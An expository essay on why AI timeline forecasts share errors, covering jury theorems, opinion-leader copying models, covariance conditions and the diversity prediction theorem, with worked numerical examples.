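# Correlated errors and the effective number of independent AI timeline forecasts

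## AI timeline forecasts and what it means for them to be independent

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, or transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, companies, bloggers and amateur forecasters have published many such forecasts. Nobody can yet check them against what happens, so readers tend to rely on combinations, such as the median answer in a survey or the average of several models.

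A combination of this sort, an aggregate, is attractive because it should err less than one person's forecast. How much less depends on where the forecasters' errors come from. If a thousand forecasters all start from one mistaken report, their average may hold little more information than the report itself. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts, each of the same quality, whose average would be as precise as the aggregate. A thousand forecasts might have an effective number of ten, or three. Any such figure depends on what "independent" means, and the everyday sense, people working apart from one another, is a poor guide.

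### What a timeline forecast contains

A forecaster who is unsure when a given kind of AI will arrive can spread probability over many years, producing a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each year. People usually quote only one or two points from this curve. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A range is the span between two points, such as the years with a 25% and a 75% chance of arrival. A forecaster can also pick a year and give the probability of arrival by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the expert panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

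Surveys rarely collect each forecaster's whole probability curve. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 for three points each. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years. The other half got fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Both steps require the analyst to make choices, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), so a survey's headline date depends partly on those choices.

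The level of ability a forecast specifies matters as much as its date. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two events sound nearly the same, but the median dates were about seventy years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting website Metaculus has an AGI question with quite different criteria. They include a two-hour conversation test with adversarial judges, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which reproduces the question. When two forecasters answer different questions, their dates can differ without either forecaster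 being wrong.

### The four kinds of forecast that analysts combine

Surveys of researchers have the largest samples. AI Impacts has run one since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 wave. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting.

Forecasting platforms draw on people who predict many things, most of them unrelated to AI. About 1,900 people have forecast the AGI question on Metaculus, and the site condenses their answers into a community median, the middle forecast, often with recent forecasts weighted more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the site's combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events, but those are quite different from AGI. Forecasters can also see the community's figure (late 2030, as of the second half of 2026) next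 to the question, and this may influence their forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which people who saw one another's predictions gave more closely correlated answers, and notes that this can worsen the crowd's performance.

Explicit models derive a date from stated assumptions. The research group Epoch AI reviewed five of them around the end of 2022. One was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. Another, Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, uses nearly none of that detail. It treats the history of AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far and estimates how likely the next ones are to succeed.

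The last type of forecast is the individual judgement, in which a named person weighs everything they know and gives a probability distribution. These judgements overlap heavily with the models. Epoch AI listed five judgement-based forecasts alongside five models, and Cotra appears in both lists, once for the report and once for a later personal forecast derived from the same model. Holden Karnofsky's judgement-based forecast also drew on several of the models. The table's ten entries therefore amount to fewer than ten independent forecasts.

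Forecasters also borrow from each other directly. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular timeline updates, described such a case in August 2026. Its model uses an estimate of how long AI's boost to programmers' speed takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, chose five, partly out of respect for two other researchers who felt it was longer. This is deference, which means adopting another person's view, wholly or partly, because of who holds it. Deference is often sensible, but if those two researchers are wrong, Kokotajlo's forecast now includes some of their error.

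### Shared and individual error

A forecaster's error is the difference between the forecast and the truth. It is the sum of a shared error, which the forecasters have in common, and an individual error, which is specific to each forecaster.

In an invented example, AGI arrives in 2040. Three people read the same report, which predicts 2032, eight years too early. Each then adjusts that date slightly for their own reasons, one to 2035, one to 2031 and one to 2030. Three other people never see the report. One of them studies computer chip prices, one the history of earlier technologies, and one the human brain.

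| Group | Forecasts | Errors in years | Average forecast | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers of one report | 2035, 2031, 2030 | −5, −9, −10 | 2032 | −8 |
| Three people with separate studies | 2045, 2031, 2050 | +5, −9, +10 | 2042 | +2 |

The individual forecasts are equally inaccurate in both groups, with errors of 5, 9 and 10 years. In the first group, the readers' private adjustments to the report's date (+3, −1 and −2 years) cancel, so their average equals the report's date and has the same error. Adding a hundred more readers would not reduce that error. In the second group, some forecasts are too early and others too late, so their errors mostly cancel in the average.

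The second group was partly lucky that its errors fell on both sides of the true date. If each person is as likely to be early as late, three independent errors all fall on the same side one time in four, and then averaging helps much less. Independent errors cancel more reliably as the group grows, but the error the readers share from the report stays the same size however many readers there are. The report might also have been right. If its date had been 2040, the three readers would have averaged exactly 2040 and beaten the second group.

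An onlooker who does not know the true date has only the forecasts to judge by, and they are misleading. The readers seem better informed because their forecasts lie within five years of each other, while the other three span nineteen years. But the spread comes only from individual errors, because a shared error moves every forecast by the same amount.

Survey error bars can mislead in the same way. The band around the average curve was narrower in the 2023 researcher survey than in the 2022 one, which Grace and colleagues attribute to a larger sample rather than to converging views. The band measures how precisely the survey estimates the average researcher's opinion, and sample size has no effect on how far that opinion is from the truth.

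According to *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), real crowds seem to have a systematic error that comes from some belief typical of the group. The paper notes that if people's errors were purely individual, with no systematic part, an analyst could get the benefit of a crowd by asking one person the same question at several different times. Few people would trust a date for AGI that came from asking one researcher fifty times.

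### Agreement, shared evidence and correlated errors

Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two forecasters' errors move together across a list of questions. If one person's error gives no clue to the other's, the correlation is 0. If one person's error is always the same positive multiple of the other's, the correlation is 1. The usual calculation first subtracts each person's average error, so it misses any bias that both people have on every question. Averaging their forecasts does not remove that bias either. AGI has only one arrival date, so an analyst has to judge the correlation from other questions or from what the forecasters relied on.

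Forecasters can agree without having correlated errors. Astronomers use the same tables and laws of motion, and they agree to the minute on when the next solar eclipse will happen, but their forecasts have practically no error to share. Agreement alone is no reason to mark forecasters down, because forecasters who all knew the truth would agree perfectly.

Forecasters who disagree can also make correlated errors. Suppose one forecaster always names a date ten years after another's, and both revise by the same amount whenever a new report comes out. A misleading report then adds the same error to both forecasts.

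A change in the spread of forecasts is hard to interpret. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and domain experts exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on one AGI question, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 42% over the tournament, while that of the experts' roughly tripled. The superforecasters may have moved closer to the truth or only closer to each other. The experts' wider spread doesn't show that their errors were unrelated either, because they could still have shared a bias towards earlier or later dates.

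Forecasts can also err together because they rely on the same evidence, even when it is reasonable to rely on it. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. Many things influenced them, but the biggest single source was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It was reasonable for all six to take the report seriously, but if the true figure is close to 1.3, all six dates are probably too early for the same reason. Treating the six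 forecasts as independent confirmations would therefore count METR's report six times.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows, in a worked example, that averaging forecasts gives shared information the right weight and private information too little. If three people read the same report, and each also finds a separate clue that justifies a date five years later than the report's, their average is five years later. Someone who had all three clues would move further than that. An analyst cannot fix this by giving one forecaster more weight, because that also gives more weight to the report. Including the report therefore does not make the average date wrong, but treating the three forecasts as independent creates too much confidence in it, because it looks as if three people had checked the report rather than just read it.

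### Independence given the true answer

Averaging requires forecasts to be conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true answer, learning one forecaster's error does not help you predict another's.

In the invented example, someone who learns that the true date is 2040, and that one reader of the report was ten years early, has good reason to guess that the other readers were early too. The report probably caused the error, and they all read it, so their errors are dependent. Among the three people with separate studies, learning that the one who studied chip prices was five years late doesn't help in guessing the error of the one who studied the brain.

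The words "given the true answer" are needed because competent forecasts are correlated with the truth, and therefore with each other. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive who hears one well-informed person say 2045 should expect the next well-informed person to name a nearby date. Forecasts are useful because of this link to the truth, but holding the truth fixed removes it as a source of correlation, leaving only the correlation between errors.

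*Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey of mathematical results about majority votes, explains that independence often fails because any common cause of people's judgements can break it. In their clearest example, an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Every juror sees the footage, and nearly all of them reach the wrong verdict. This would happen even if the jurors sat in separate rooms and never spoke to each other.

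Forecasters' errors can also have a common cause other than shared evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the temperature of the jury room, which can make all the jurors sharper or duller together. In AI surveys, the wording of the question can be a common cause. Grace and colleagues assigned two wordings at random, so the two halves of the sample should have known equally much about AI. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the median date for machines that beat humans at every task 17 years ahead, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Whatever the right answer is, at least one wording pushed a large group away from it in the same direction, and surveying more people with that wording would not have removed the error.

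### Shared error in recent AI forecasts

Although forecasts of AGI can't yet be checked against an outcome, forecasts of smaller steps can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In the most extreme case, the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, found by AI, in September 2026.

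Errors with no common cause would have fallen on both sides of the truth in roughly equal numbers, so errors mostly on one side are fair evidence of a shared cause. The evidence is weaker than it would be if each missed question were a separate mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd, whose own forecasts were also too low, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a partial return to the old pace then underestimated progress on many benchmarks for the same reason.

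The pattern is not universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close to the actual result on the tests of AI ability it examined. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. A few dozen respondents had written down their reasoning, which seemed to explain the miss. Many cited the test's difficulty without extending its existing trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Either idea could occur to many intelligent people separately, without their reading the same report or talking to each other.

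## Condorcet's jury theorem and its independence condition

Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known mathematical argument for trusting crowds, is about votes, so applying it to timelines requires turning dates into votes. On the question "Will AGI arrive by 2035?", a forecaster votes yes if their median date is 2035 or earlier, and no otherwise. With an odd number of forecasters, the majority votes yes exactly when the middle date in the group is 2035 or earlier. The theorem therefore also applies to the median dates that surveys and forecasting platforms publish.

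The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. Its competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. Its independence premise is that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. If both premises hold, then among groups with an odd number of voters, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

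If n voters are each independently right with probability p, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Summing over every k above n/2 gives the probability of a correct majority. If p is 0.6, three voters are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. This rises to 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, and over many tosses the share of right answers settles near 60%, which is above half.

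The premise that everyone is equally competent matters less than it seems. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that very large groups still become almost infallible if their average competence is above one half. In small groups, though, adding less competent voters can make the majority less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, two people are each right 90% of the time and three others are each right 60%. A majority of the five is right 87% of the time, so either of the two best people would do better alone.

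Independence matters much more. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if independent voters were each right only 51% of the time, a majority vote among 100,000 of them would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. Real electorates are far less reliable, and they attribute the discrepancy to the independence premise.

### Copying an opinion leader

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied majority voting when votes are not independent. In the model that later authors adopted, each voter hears an opinion leader's verdict and copies it with probability c. Otherwise the voter relies on their own private judgement. These private judgements are independent, and each is right with probability p, as is the leader's verdict.

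When the leader is right, copying raises each voter's probability of being right from p to c + (1 − c)p, and the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right.

When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they don't copy the leader and they judge correctly, which has probability (1 − c)p. The majority of a large group will be right only if this probability is above 1/2, which requires c < 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.6, the limit on c is one in six. A large group outvotes a mistaken leader when c is below the limit, but above it the group repeats the leader's errors and its accuracy approaches the leader's own.

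This table gives the probability of a correct majority when p is 0.6 and the leader does not vote:

| Voters | No copying | 10% chance of copying | 20% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 98% | 91% | 74% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 64% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |

In the last column, accuracy falls as the group grows. If the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.48. A majority of 101 such voters is still right by luck about a third of the time, but a majority of 10,001 almost never is. Grofman and colleagues use the same numbers and put the majority's accuracy at 60% for a group of any size, but accuracy only approaches 60% when the group is very large.

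Even when copying stays below the limit, the group must be larger to reach the same accuracy. A 95% chance of a correct majority requires about 65 voters if nobody copies, about 200 if the chance of copying is 10%, and about 3,300 if it is 15%.

The limit on copying rises with voters' competence. It is 29% when p is 0.7 and 44% when p is 0.9, but it never reaches one half. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to voters of unequal ability, choices among many options, and a leader of any ability. The limit is then d/(d + 1), where d is the smallest gap between the average probability of voting for the right option and the average probability of voting for a wrong one. With two options, d is 2p − 1, which gives the same limit as before.

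The leader's ability doesn't affect the limit, but it determines how much harm the copying does. If the leader is right 95% of the time, a large crowd that copies too much is also right 95% of the time. This is much better than one voter with p = 0.6, but no better than the leader alone.

### Evidence that misleads everyone

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake, like the jurors who all saw the same misleading footage. Dietrich and Spiekermann give another example, in which a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers all see the same banks' accounts, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they may also interpret the figures using the same mistaken theory about how strongly credit risks are correlated.

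Suppose that the available evidence favors the right answer on 80% of questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%. Each voter interprets the evidence with some individual error, and is right with probability two thirds when it favors the right answer and one third when it favors the wrong one. Over all questions, a voter is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's case. But a majority vote among 101 voters is right only about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the voters were independent. A million voters would do no better, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

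AGI will arrive at most once, so this 80% describes a whole class of questions. For "AGI by 2035?" alone, a very large majority is almost certainly right if today's evidence is good and almost certainly wrong if it is misleading. The vote can't be used to tell which is the case, because we would expect the same two-to-one majority for yes if the answer is yes and the evidence is good, or if the answer is no and the evidence is misleading.

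Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a jury can fail even if it interprets all the evidence perfectly, because the evidence can be compatible with either verdict. AGI forecasters seem likely to face the same problem, since the date of AGI may depend on wars, laws and investment decisions that haven't happened yet.

### The tension between independence and competence

A natural repair is to hold the shared evidence fixed. For any fixed set of benchmark results, reports and background theories, the remaining differences between forecasters are individual, so their votes could well be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann revise the independence premise this way, requiring votes to be independent given the "problem", meaning the true answer together with every common cause of the votes.

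This repair undermines the competence premise. A forecaster may be right on 60% of all yes-or-no questions about technology. But if everything the forecasters share is held fixed, competence means the chance of reaching the right answer from that particular evidence, and that chance is below one half when the evidence is misleading. An analyst can therefore defend competence across all questions taken together, but can defend independence only for a single, fully described problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the two premises are logically compatible but that realistic problems almost never satisfy both.

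One possible exception is a group whose members can each produce new evidence, such as doctors who run separate tests on the same patient. Even then, something about the patient's body could distort every test. AGI forecasters are further from independence, since none of them can run an experiment that reveals the date.

Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by weakening the competence premise. A voter's chance of being right may fall below one half on some problems, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, a chance of 0.7 must be at least as common as a chance of 0.3. With this premise and the revised independence premise, they prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems on which voters are more likely right than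 wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong, rather than approaching 1 as in Condorcet's theorem. In the example with misleading evidence, the limit is 80%.

The weaker premise is still restrictive, as another of their examples shows. Suppose half of all problems are easy, so that each voter is right with probability 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, so that each voter is right with probability 0.49. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority vote of a huge group is right only 50% of the time, because it gets every misleading problem wrong.

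Accuracy can also fall and then recover as a jury grows. The economist Serguei Kaniovski found that this can happen when all members are equally competent and every pair has the same positive correlation. It happens, for instance, in an invented case where everyone is right on 30% of questions, each voter is right with probability 0.54 on another 40%, and each is right with probability 0.28 on the last 30%.

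| Voters | Probability of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 11 | 56% |
| 101 | 62% |
| 1,001 | 70% |

On the misleading questions, a single voter is sometimes right by luck, but a majority of 11 is right much less often. On the middling questions, each voter is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, so it takes hundreds of votes for the majority to become clearly more accurate than one voter. A panel of a dozen forecasters could therefore be less reliable than one of its members, even if a panel of a thousand would be more reliable.

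### When correlated groups still become reliable

Independence is sufficient for the majority of a large group to be almost certainly correct, but it isn't necessary. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Some pairs of voters may be closely correlated as long as most are not.

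Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends this result to many other ways of combining judgements, including averaging numerical estimates. His proof uses covariance, which is positive when two people's errors tend to go the same way and grows with the size of those errors. He requires each person's vote or estimate to point to the truth in expectation, which for an average of dates means that nobody is systematically early or late. He also limits how fast individual unpredictability may grow as the group gets larger. His main condition is that the average covariance between pairs of people goes to zero as the group grows. Under these conditions, the combined answer becomes almost certain to be right or, for a numerical estimate, very close to the truth.

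This allows considerable local dependence. Suppose 1,000 forecasters work in teams of ten, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each team and none between teams. Each forecaster then has 9 correlated colleagues and 990 uncorrelated ones, so the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.005. With 10,000 forecasters in teams of ten, it is about 0.0005. Pivato proves a similar result for social networks in which people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts. Large groups converge on the truth if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the group, even if a few people have very many.

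A source that reaches a fixed share of the group keeps the average covariance above zero as the group grows, unless negative correlations elsewhere offset it. If 30% of forecasters rely on one report, about 9% of all pairs share it, however large the group is. Pivato also describes an earlier result by Dietrich and Christian List that if everyone draws on the same small set of unreliable sources, even a vast crowd can be no more reliable than that set.

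### Conditions that timeline forecasters could meet

Whether forecasters are competent on "AGI by 2035?" depends partly on the year in the question. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033, and shared evidence leads forecasters to dates scattered around 2038. A large majority will correctly answer no for 2028 and yes for 2045, but the majority will wrongly answer no for any cutoff from 2033 to 2037. The shared five-year bias therefore makes the majority wrong only for some cutoffs, and an analyst can't tell which ones without knowing the true date.

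Very specific questions cause a further problem, which the philosopher David Estlund raised against jury theorems in general. Nearly everyone would vote no on "Will AGI arrive during 2034?", so nearly everyone would be wrong if it did arrive that year. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this threatens the theorem only when one answer is much more specific than the other. "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" is less lopsided, and analysts can also choose a cutoff that divides opinion more evenly.

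Private surveys might keep direct copying below one in six because respondents don't see one another's answers, though they may have adopted someone's date beforehand. Copying is easier on Metaculus, which shows the community's forecast next to the question. One survey asked people in the field whom they defer to on timelines, but even a full list of names would not give the probability of copying. Several leaders are safer than one if their errors differ, but Karge and colleagues note that in the worst case they all err together, which has the same effect as having one leader. Prominent forecasters who borrow from each other's models come close to this worst case.

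Most deference is also partial, which the opinion-leader model leaves out. If someone's own estimate is 2045 and a respected colleague says 2031, moving halfway gives 2038, and their vote is still no. If their own estimate is 2037, moving halfway gives 2034 and changes their vote to yes. Partial deference therefore affects the majority mainly through people whose dates are already near the cutoff, whereas it affects an average of dates through everyone who defers. A different formula applies to averages, in which the correlation between errors limits how much extra forecasters can help.

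Forecasters could more easily meet Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised independence premise, which allows them to share evidence as long as they don't then copy one another's votes. However, accuracy has a lower ceiling under this premise, and nobody knows how high the ceiling is for AGI. Critics say that jury theorems rely on unknown quantities. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that one need only accept some inequalities, such as that voters are more often competent than not. This is a fair defence of the claim that larger groups do better, but someone deciding how far to trust a median date of 2035 also needs to know how often this kind of evidence misleads, and the theorem can't supply that number.

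Pivato's condition seems the hardest for the field as a whole to meet. Average covariance goes to zero only if new forecasters keep bringing new sources, but most people who join a survey or platform have read about the same AI systems and benchmark results as everyone already there. A research group whose members all use one private model adds little to average covariance by comparison, provided the group is a small part of the total.

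Forecasters may still benefit from talking to one another despite these results. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can improve a group's judgment even though it gives the members more evidence in common, because it can turn a problem that most of them would get wrong into one that most get right. A forecaster who explains why a benchmark exaggerates what AI can do might correct a hundred forecasts. A persuasive but mistaken explanation would spread just as easily, so the benefit depends on whether good arguments persuade forecasters more often than bad ones.

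## Averaging forecasts and the diversity prediction theorem

A majority vote uses only which side of a cutoff each forecaster falls on. An average of dates also uses the distances between them, and its error follows an exact rule, which Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

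The average squared error is the mean of the individual forecasters' squared errors. The spread, which Page calls diversity and statisticians call variance, is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average. When the forecasts are dates, all three quantities are in squared years.

The theorem can be proved by splitting each forecaster's error into two parts. If the forecasts are x₁ to xₙ, their average is c and the true date is θ, then xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ). Squaring this gives (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². When we average over all the forecasters, the first term becomes the spread, and the last is unchanged because it is the same for everyone. The middle term vanishes because the distances of the forecasts from their own average add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the average, which is the theorem rearranged.

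Machine-learning researchers call this identity the ambiguity decomposition. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1995 for ensembles, groups of models that jointly produce one prediction. The review *Ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists it among the explanations of why ensembles work.

Here is the identity for three invented groups of forecasters, with a true date of 2035:

| Forecasts | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
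|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2040, 2050 | 2040 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 25 |
| 2040, 2050, 2060 | 2050 | 291.7 | 66.7 | 225 |
| 2040, 2060, 2080 | 2060 | 891.7 | 266.7 | 625 |

Since the spread is never negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the average squared error. Page calls this the "crowd beats averages" law. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a few very bad forecasts can dominate the average squared error. If the true year is 2035 and four people forecast 2034, 2036, 2037 and 2093, their average is 2050, which is 15 years off, though three of the four are within two years. The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to using the theorem to argue that people should give up their own view for the average one. The objection seems right, because the law compares the crowd's squared error only with the average for its members. It doesn't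 show that someone with good grounds for thinking they are better informed than most should adopt the crowd's view.

### What the spread leaves out

The proof doesn't assume that the forecasters are independent. The identity holds for three strangers and for three people who read the same report, so it can't be used to show that a crowd forecasts well.

The second group in the table has the same dates as the first, each moved ten years later, as might happen if all three people relied on the same misleading report. The spread stays at 66.7, but the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225. Until AGI arrives, an analyst can calculate only the spread, and so can't use these figures to tell which group is more accurate.

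A more diverse group isn't necessarily more accurate either. Adding a forecaster helps only if the spread rises by more than the average squared error. Suppose a fourth person joins the forecasters who said 2030, 2040 and 2050. If the newcomer says 2020, the spread rises by 58 and the average squared error by only 33, and the new average, 2035, is exactly right. If the newcomer says 2080, the spread rises by 283 but the average squared error rises by 483, and the average moves from 2040 to 2050, further from the true date. Without knowing the true date, no one could tell which newcomer would improve the forecast.

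### The dispute over what diversity causes

Making a crowd more diverse does not necessarily make it more accurate, even though spread enters the equation with a minus sign. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) calls it a significant mathematical mistake to conclude otherwise, as some readers do. Both terms on the right-hand side depend on the same forecasts, so changing the spread generally changes the average squared error too, and the crowd's error can rise or fall. In one of Romaniega's two-person examples, the spread more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger. The average squared error can also never be smaller than the spread, so a very diverse group must contain some very inaccurate people.

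A large collective error requires only that the average squared error be much larger than the diversity. The third group in the table is collectively off by 25 years, even though it is the most diverse of the three. Romaniega is partly criticizing a lecture in which Page explained the madness of crowds differently. Page said that a large collective error requires a large average error and small diversity, and so comes from like-minded people who are all wrong.

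The closest thing to a reply is a passage from Page's book *The Diversity Bonus* that Romaniega quotes. Page writes that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals, because high diversity requires a high average error. The best method, according to Page, is to search the possible groups for the one whose diversity is closest to its average error. This answers the charge of misunderstanding the identity, but it helps little with AGI forecasts because the search requires knowing how wrong each forecaster was.

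Whether diverse crowds do better in practice is a separate, empirical question. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* reports a test in which students in São Paulo guessed how many candies a jar held, how long a paper strip was and how many pages a book had. The researchers then drew thousands of random groups from these guesses and compared each group's spread with its error. If diversity helped, spread and error would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was between −0.01 and 0.07 for the candies and between −0.11 and 0.28 for the strip, depending on group size. This is good evidence against using spread as a sign of accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether diverse sources help, because random groups from one pool of students differ in spread only by chance.

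*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, defines diversity differently, as a low correlation between one model's errors and the others'. When the researchers fitted a formula to combine the models' forecasts, models with less correlated errors tended to receive more weight (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy. The study also cites research in which human crowds were more accurate when their members' judgements were less correlated, even after allowing for individual accuracy. This is some evidence that diversity improves accuracy, but it concerns correlations between errors, which the spread of forecasts on a single question doesn't measure.

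### Bias, variance and covariance

Page's identity describes one set of forecasts after the fact. To see what dependence does, one has to ask how large the average's error tends to be over many similar questions, or over the many ways the available evidence could have turned out. *DICE* (2021), a paper on ensembles of neural networks, credits the answer to Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano (1996):

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance/n + (1 − 1/n) × covariance

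Here n is the number of forecasters. The bias is how early or late their forecasts are on average across all those possibilities. The variance is how much a typical forecaster's date varies around its own expected value. The last term contains the average covariance between pairs of forecasters, which also appears in Pivato's condition.

The variance of an average of n forecasts is a sum of n² terms divided by n². Of these terms, n are the forecasters' own variances and the other n(n − 1) are covariances between one forecaster and another, which gives the fractions 1/n and (n − 1)/n. As the group grows, the variances matter less and the covariances make up nearly the whole sum.

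Suppose nobody is biased and each forecaster's error has a variance of 100, so that a typical error is ten years. If the covariance between forecasters' errors is zero, the expected squared error of the average is 10 for ten forecasters and 0.1 for a thousand. If the covariance is 40, the expected squared error is 46 for ten forecasters and about 40 for a thousand. The extra forecasters hardly help in this second case, and the typical error stays above 6.3 years however many are added. The effective number of forecasts expresses this limit as an equivalent number of independent forecasters.

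The formula also explains why an analyst can't work backwards from the spread. In a very large group whose members all have the same bias, the expected spread is the variance minus the covariance. Many different crowds have the same difference. These three have no bias:

| Variance of each forecaster | Covariance | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
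| 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 160 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

Their forecasts would look equally scattered, but the typical error of the average runs from almost nothing to ten years.

A misleading report can count as either bias or covariance, depending on whether one treats its date as variable or fixed. If the report could have given a date that was too early or too late, its error moves everyone's dates together, which is covariance. If one takes the report as given, the forecasts may vary independently around its date, but they all have the same bias.

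Bias also explains why averaging many guesses worked worse than averaging a few for the candy jar. The jar held 636 candies, but the average of all 105 guesses was 531. Random groups of five had the best chance, 14%, of averaging within 5% of the truth, and one student picked at random was more likely to come that close than a group of twenty or more. The averages of small groups varied enough that some landed near the truth by luck, while those of large groups stayed close to the students' shared underestimate. For the paper strip, where the overall average was less than 2% too short, larger groups always did better.

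People who build ensembles use the formula to design them. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) recommends lowering the covariance without changing bias or variance, and notes that it is hard to maximise spread without affecting bias. The equivalent for timelines would be to recruit equally capable forecasters who work from different evidence, rather than forecasters who predict extreme dates.

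### Medians and logarithmic scales

Surveys and forecasting platforms usually publish medians, and Page's identity fails for those. The proof requires the forecasts' differences from the mean to add up to zero, which is generally not true of the median. If the forecasts are 2030, 2032 and 2070 and AGI arrives in 2060, the median is 28 years early. Its squared error is 784, larger than the three forecasts' average squared error of 595. The mean, 2044, is only 16 years early.

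The median has a different guarantee, which is that at least half the forecasters are always at least as far from the truth as it is. If the median is too early, everyone who named that date or an earlier one is at least as wrong, and they make up at least half the group. Extreme answers also have little effect on the median. Someone who says "never" counts as one more late forecast, whereas a mean of dates can't include "never". Shared error, however, moves the median as much as the mean.

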